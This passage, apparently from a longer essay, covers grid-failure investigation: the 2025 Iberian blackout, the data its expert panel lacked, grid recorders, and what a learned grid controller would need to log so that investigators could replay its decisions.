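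Even when equipment follows written rules, its behavior can become impossible to replay. NERC mentions inverters still in service whose manufacturers had gone out of business, and dismantled test laboratories that engineers might have to rebuild.

Losses of generation continued after that one setting was changed. *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*, a report by WECC, which oversees grid reliability in western North America, covers four losses in 2024, including one of 1,046 MW in March. In an earlier case in Utah, according to the American Public Power Association, NERC found that protection and controls inside each solar plant had responded unreliably to a fault elsewhere.

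### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, leaving more than 50 million people without electricity. European law required an expert panel to investigate. Its 49 members came from grid operators, regulators and related bodies, and its two leaders worked for operators in Austria and Hungary, which the blackout had not affected (ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026)). ENTSO-E is the association of European transmission system operators, which run high-voltage grids. Like air accident investigators, the panel aimed to prevent a recurrence, not to assign liability.

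The collapse began with voltage, which depends partly on reactive power. Reactive power is energy that flows back and forth in each cycle of the alternating current without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. The table condenses the timeline in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the panel's final report.

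| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | Power oscillates at 0.63 Hz, driven by converters in southern Spain |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | A slower oscillation spreads across the European grid |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin rising, and large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
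| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

Operators had calmed the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but these measures also raised the voltage. Spanish rules added to the problem by letting renewable plants absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. For example, a plant that absorbs 1 megavar (Mvar, the unit of reactive power) for every 5 MW it produces will absorb 80 Mvar instead of 100 when its output falls from 500 MW to 400 MW, which pushes the voltage up. A plant that disconnects absorbs nothing, so each disconnection raised the voltage further and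 made the next more likely.

Other controls were insufficient. Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Operators had to manually connect shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. Only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), and operators had no time to connect the rest.

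All of this equipment followed fixed rules or human commands, as far as the panel's findings show. Yet nobody could have predicted its behaviour from the official requirements. The panel found that many protection settings differed from those requirements, and that some plants disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated. Several conventional power stations seemed to be using the manufacturer's default settings for voltage support. A grid operator that does not know a plant's real settings has much the same trouble predicting its behaviour as one that cannot interpret a neural network, although an engineer can still read the settings off the equipment.

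### What the panel could not find out

The panel's first report, in October 2025, drew on more than 300 gigabytes of data, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, has its own "black box", a store of millions of data points on how it ran the system that day. However, Gouverneur's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal* reports that good data were significantly difficult to get from several Spanish distributors and power producers connected to the grid, which delayed the investigation. ENTSO-E (2025) had written to the Spanish ministry in May 2025 about the data it needed.

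The owners of several plants that disconnected before the blackout told the panel they had no fault records, so it could not determine why those plants disconnected. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April'* (2026) also quotes the panel's warning that many events happened very close together and that some records were not timed accurately enough to put them in order. The 928 MW disappeared from several regions in about a second, so a clock error of that size could reverse the recorded order of two disconnections.

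Investigators also lacked data on small solar systems. According to pv magazine, distributors had no production data for units below 1 MW, but two inverter manufacturers volunteered combined figures for their own devices. These showed a clear link between rising voltage and rooftop systems disconnecting. That is good evidence that most of the inverters were responding to voltage, but combined figures cannot show whether any particular inverter used the right threshold. The trade publication Digital Substation also reports that there were too few synchronized measuring devices to reconstruct the oscillations fully.

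The companies involved drew different conclusions from the data they held. In June 2025, Red Eléctrica (2025) blamed the oscillations on possible internal anomalies at a power plant and called three losses of generation defective. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, emphasized poor voltage control across the Spanish system and more than a hundred manual switching actions by operators that morning. EPRI stresses that the review does not assign blame, but two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for it, and Iberdrola supplied the measurements it used, including readings from 74 points on the grid. The panel's findings support parts of both accounts, which is a good reason to give such work to people whose employers were not involved.

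The panel also simulated how the blackout might have unfolded under different conditions. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* reports the panel's finding that even much higher inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the European grid. Some commentators had blamed a lack of inertia. Larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the cascade. Any such simulation needs assumptions about the plants whose disconnections nobody could explain, so these general results are more reliable than an exact figure for the reserves needed would be.

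Several of the panel's recommendations concern evidence:

- more phasor measurement units, which take synchronized readings across the grid
- a standard procedure for saving a common model of the grid's state right after a major event
- a permanent framework for sharing data, so that investigators do not have to negotiate legal terms each time
- drills to ensure that companies can deliver standardized forensic data within 24 hours
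- a routine check after every unexpected disconnection

The recommendations are voluntary. If companies follow them, the next panel should get its data much sooner, but a 24-hour deadline won't help if a plant didn't record the fault.

### What grid recorders leave out

Grid investigators use four main kinds of record.

| Recorder | What it stores | Typical rate |
|---|---|---|
| Control-room monitoring (SCADA) | Power, voltage and switch positions | Every few seconds |
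| Fault recorder | The full voltage and current waves around a trigger | Thousands of readings a second |
| Sequence-of-events recorder | Each switch or relay operation, with its time | One entry per event |
| Phasor measurement unit | The size and angle of the waves | Tens of readings a second |

Phasor measurement units rely on satellite clocks because small timing errors distort the angles they measure. At 50 Hz, a clock error of one millisecond shifts the measured angle by 18 degrees. With accurate clocks, investigators can compare angles measured hundreds of kilometres apart and see which parts of a grid are swinging against each other.

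Regulations specify similar data. The EU's 2016 rules for connecting generators require larger new plants to record voltage, frequency, active power (the kind that does useful work) and reactive power. In North America, NERC has since written PRC-028-1, a recording standard for inverter-based plants that covers inverter fault codes as well as grid measurements.

Fault codes are useful, but like the pump controller's "tank nearly full", they record a conclusion without the evidence for it. In the Blue Cut event, a low-frequency code would have identified the reason for the shutdown without showing that the frequency was actually normal. Grid recorders can show what happened outside the controller, but investigators would need its exact inputs and internal state to rerun it, and neither the recorders nor the code contains those.

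### Learned controllers in industry

Some industrial sites already use learned controllers. In 2018 Google announced that one was adjusting the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible settings would affect energy use. The system chose from the settings that met its safety constraints, and a local control system checked the choice before applying it. Operators could take back control at any time.

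In early 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a controller trained by reinforcement learning run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. The plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the controller for regular use the following year.

The companies' announcements describe energy savings, product quality and safeguards, but not which data the controllers log or how long anyone keeps the logs. The companies may well keep detailed logs, since engineers need them to improve such systems. Storage would hardly be an obstacle, because if a cooling controller read 5,000 sensors every five minutes at 4 bytes each, a day's inputs would take up less than 6 megabytes.

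### A minimum record

Suppose a grid operator uses a learned controller to switch shunt reactors in one region. Each second, the controller receives 2,000 readings and decides whether to connect or disconnect a reactor. One afternoon it disconnects a reactor at a substation where the voltage is already 418 kilovolts (kV), just below the 420 kV limit. The voltage jumps, and a nearby solar plant disconnects. To explain the controller's choice, investigators would need at least the following.

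| Item | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Inputs as received | Did the controller receive 418 kV, or an old or false reading? |
| Timestamps | Which readings had arrived when it made the choice, and how old were they? |
| Model version | Which trained parameters and settings made the choice? |
| Internal state | What had it carried over from earlier readings? |
| Candidate actions and their scores | Did it consider leaving the reactor connected, and how close was the choice? |
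| Constraints and overrides | Did the learned part choose this action, or did a safety rule replace its choice? |
| Operator actions | Had someone changed a limit or blocked a piece of equipment? |
| Messages from other controllers | Was it responding to something another controller had announced? |

The controller must record the numbers that entered the model, after any filtering or scaling. It must also record when each reading was measured and when it arrived, using synchronized clocks. Without both times, investigators could have a correct record of the substation voltage and not know that a communication fault delayed the reading by three minutes.

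Industrial controllers often combine a learned part with written limits, as Google's did. If the log contains only the final command, investigators cannot tell whether the network produced a bad command or a safety rule rejected a better one. When a network produces a single command without scoring alternatives, the operator should log that command before and after the limits are applied.

A controller that keeps learning in operation also needs the checkpoints and update data that would let investigators rebuild the version that acted.

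At 4 bytes per reading, the inputs take up

2,000 × 4 × 86,400 = 691,200,000 bytes,

or 691 megabytes a day. That is less than eight uncompressed car cameras produce in one second. Adding 8 bytes of timing for every reading brings the total to about 2.1 gigabytes. If the controller also stored 1,000 numbers of internal state and 200 numbers describing candidate actions each second, the daily total would be about 2.5 gigabytes. A one-terabyte drive would hold over a year of this, so there is little reason to wait for a trigger before saving it.

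Controllers that work directly on the voltage wave produce far more data. An inverter that reads three voltages and three currents 10,000 times a second, at 4 bytes each, produces about 21 gigabytes a day, and a large solar plant may have hundreds of inverters. It therefore makes sense to save these readings only when an event such as a shutdown triggers a recording. Ten-second recordings around each shutdown would take up only 2.4 megabytes per inverter, and would have let the Blue Cut investigators replay what each inverter had measured at its terminals.

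### Replaying the controller alone

Investigators would first replay the log through the preserved controller to check that it disconnects the reactor again with the same scores. Suppose the log contains a message from a neighbouring company's controller that it was about to connect its own reactor. That connection would have lowered the voltage, so disconnecting the first reactor might have been reasonable. Investigators can delete the message and run the replay again. If the controller now leaves its reactor connected, the message was a but-for cause of the command. If it still disconnects the reactor, they should look at its other inputs and its training.

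A human operator had blocked the second reactor for maintenance, but the announcement was never withdrawn. The first controller's log cannot contain this information, so investigators also need the other company's operator log.

### Adding the grid and the other controllers

To find out whether a different command would have kept the solar plant connected, investigators need a closed-loop resimulation with a model of the grid. For a rough estimate, the change in voltage is the normal voltage times the change in reactive power, divided by the grid's short-circuit power, a measure of its strength. If the reactor absorbs 150 Mvar and the short-circuit power at the substation is 6,000 megavolt-amperes, disconnecting it raises the voltage by

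400 × 150 ÷ 6,000 = 10 kV,

from 418 to 428 kV. The solar plant should tolerate 440 kV, but its owner has left the threshold at 425. The plant disconnects and stops absorbing 60 Mvar, which adds another 4 kV.

| Simulated run | Highest voltage | Solar plant |
|---|---|---|
| Everything as recorded | 432 kV | Disconnects |
| First reactor stays connected | 418 kV | Stays connected |
| Plant's threshold corrected to 440 kV | 428 kV | Stays connected |
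| Second reactor connects at the same time, as announced | 418 kV | Stays connected |

The first run has to match the voltages that independent grid recorders stored. If it does, the other three runs show that the plant's disconnection had at least three but-for causes. Correcting the threshold would have kept the plant running, but only the other two changes would also have kept the voltage within its limit.

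The simulator must use the settings that were in use at the time of the accident. A simulation with the required 440 kV instead of the plant's 425 kV would not have reproduced the accident. NERC's simulations after the Blue Cut fire used one generic model for every solar plant and could not represent the wrong frequency estimates. This was acceptable because the simulations were meant to estimate how much solar power a single fault might interrupt, but investigators could not have used them to explain why 700 MW disconnected for low frequency.

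Some faults appear only when the controllers run together. Suppose two identical controllers are set to keep the same voltage between 405 and 415 kV, and each has a reactor that lowers it by 10 kV. At 419 kV, either controller alone could bring the voltage down to 409. If both connect their reactors at once, it falls to 399. Both then disconnect them, the voltage returns to 419, and the cycle repeats. If investigators replay each controller separately on its recorded inputs, it makes a sensible choice every time. They have to run the two together to see that the simultaneous switching causes the swings, and that a short delay in one controller would stop them.

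Rival companies that don't want to hand over their software for such a test could each run their own controller and exchange only measurements, messages and commands with a shared simulator. Investigators would then need a hash of each installed version, deposited before the accident, to confirm that each company was testing the same controller it had on the grid that day.
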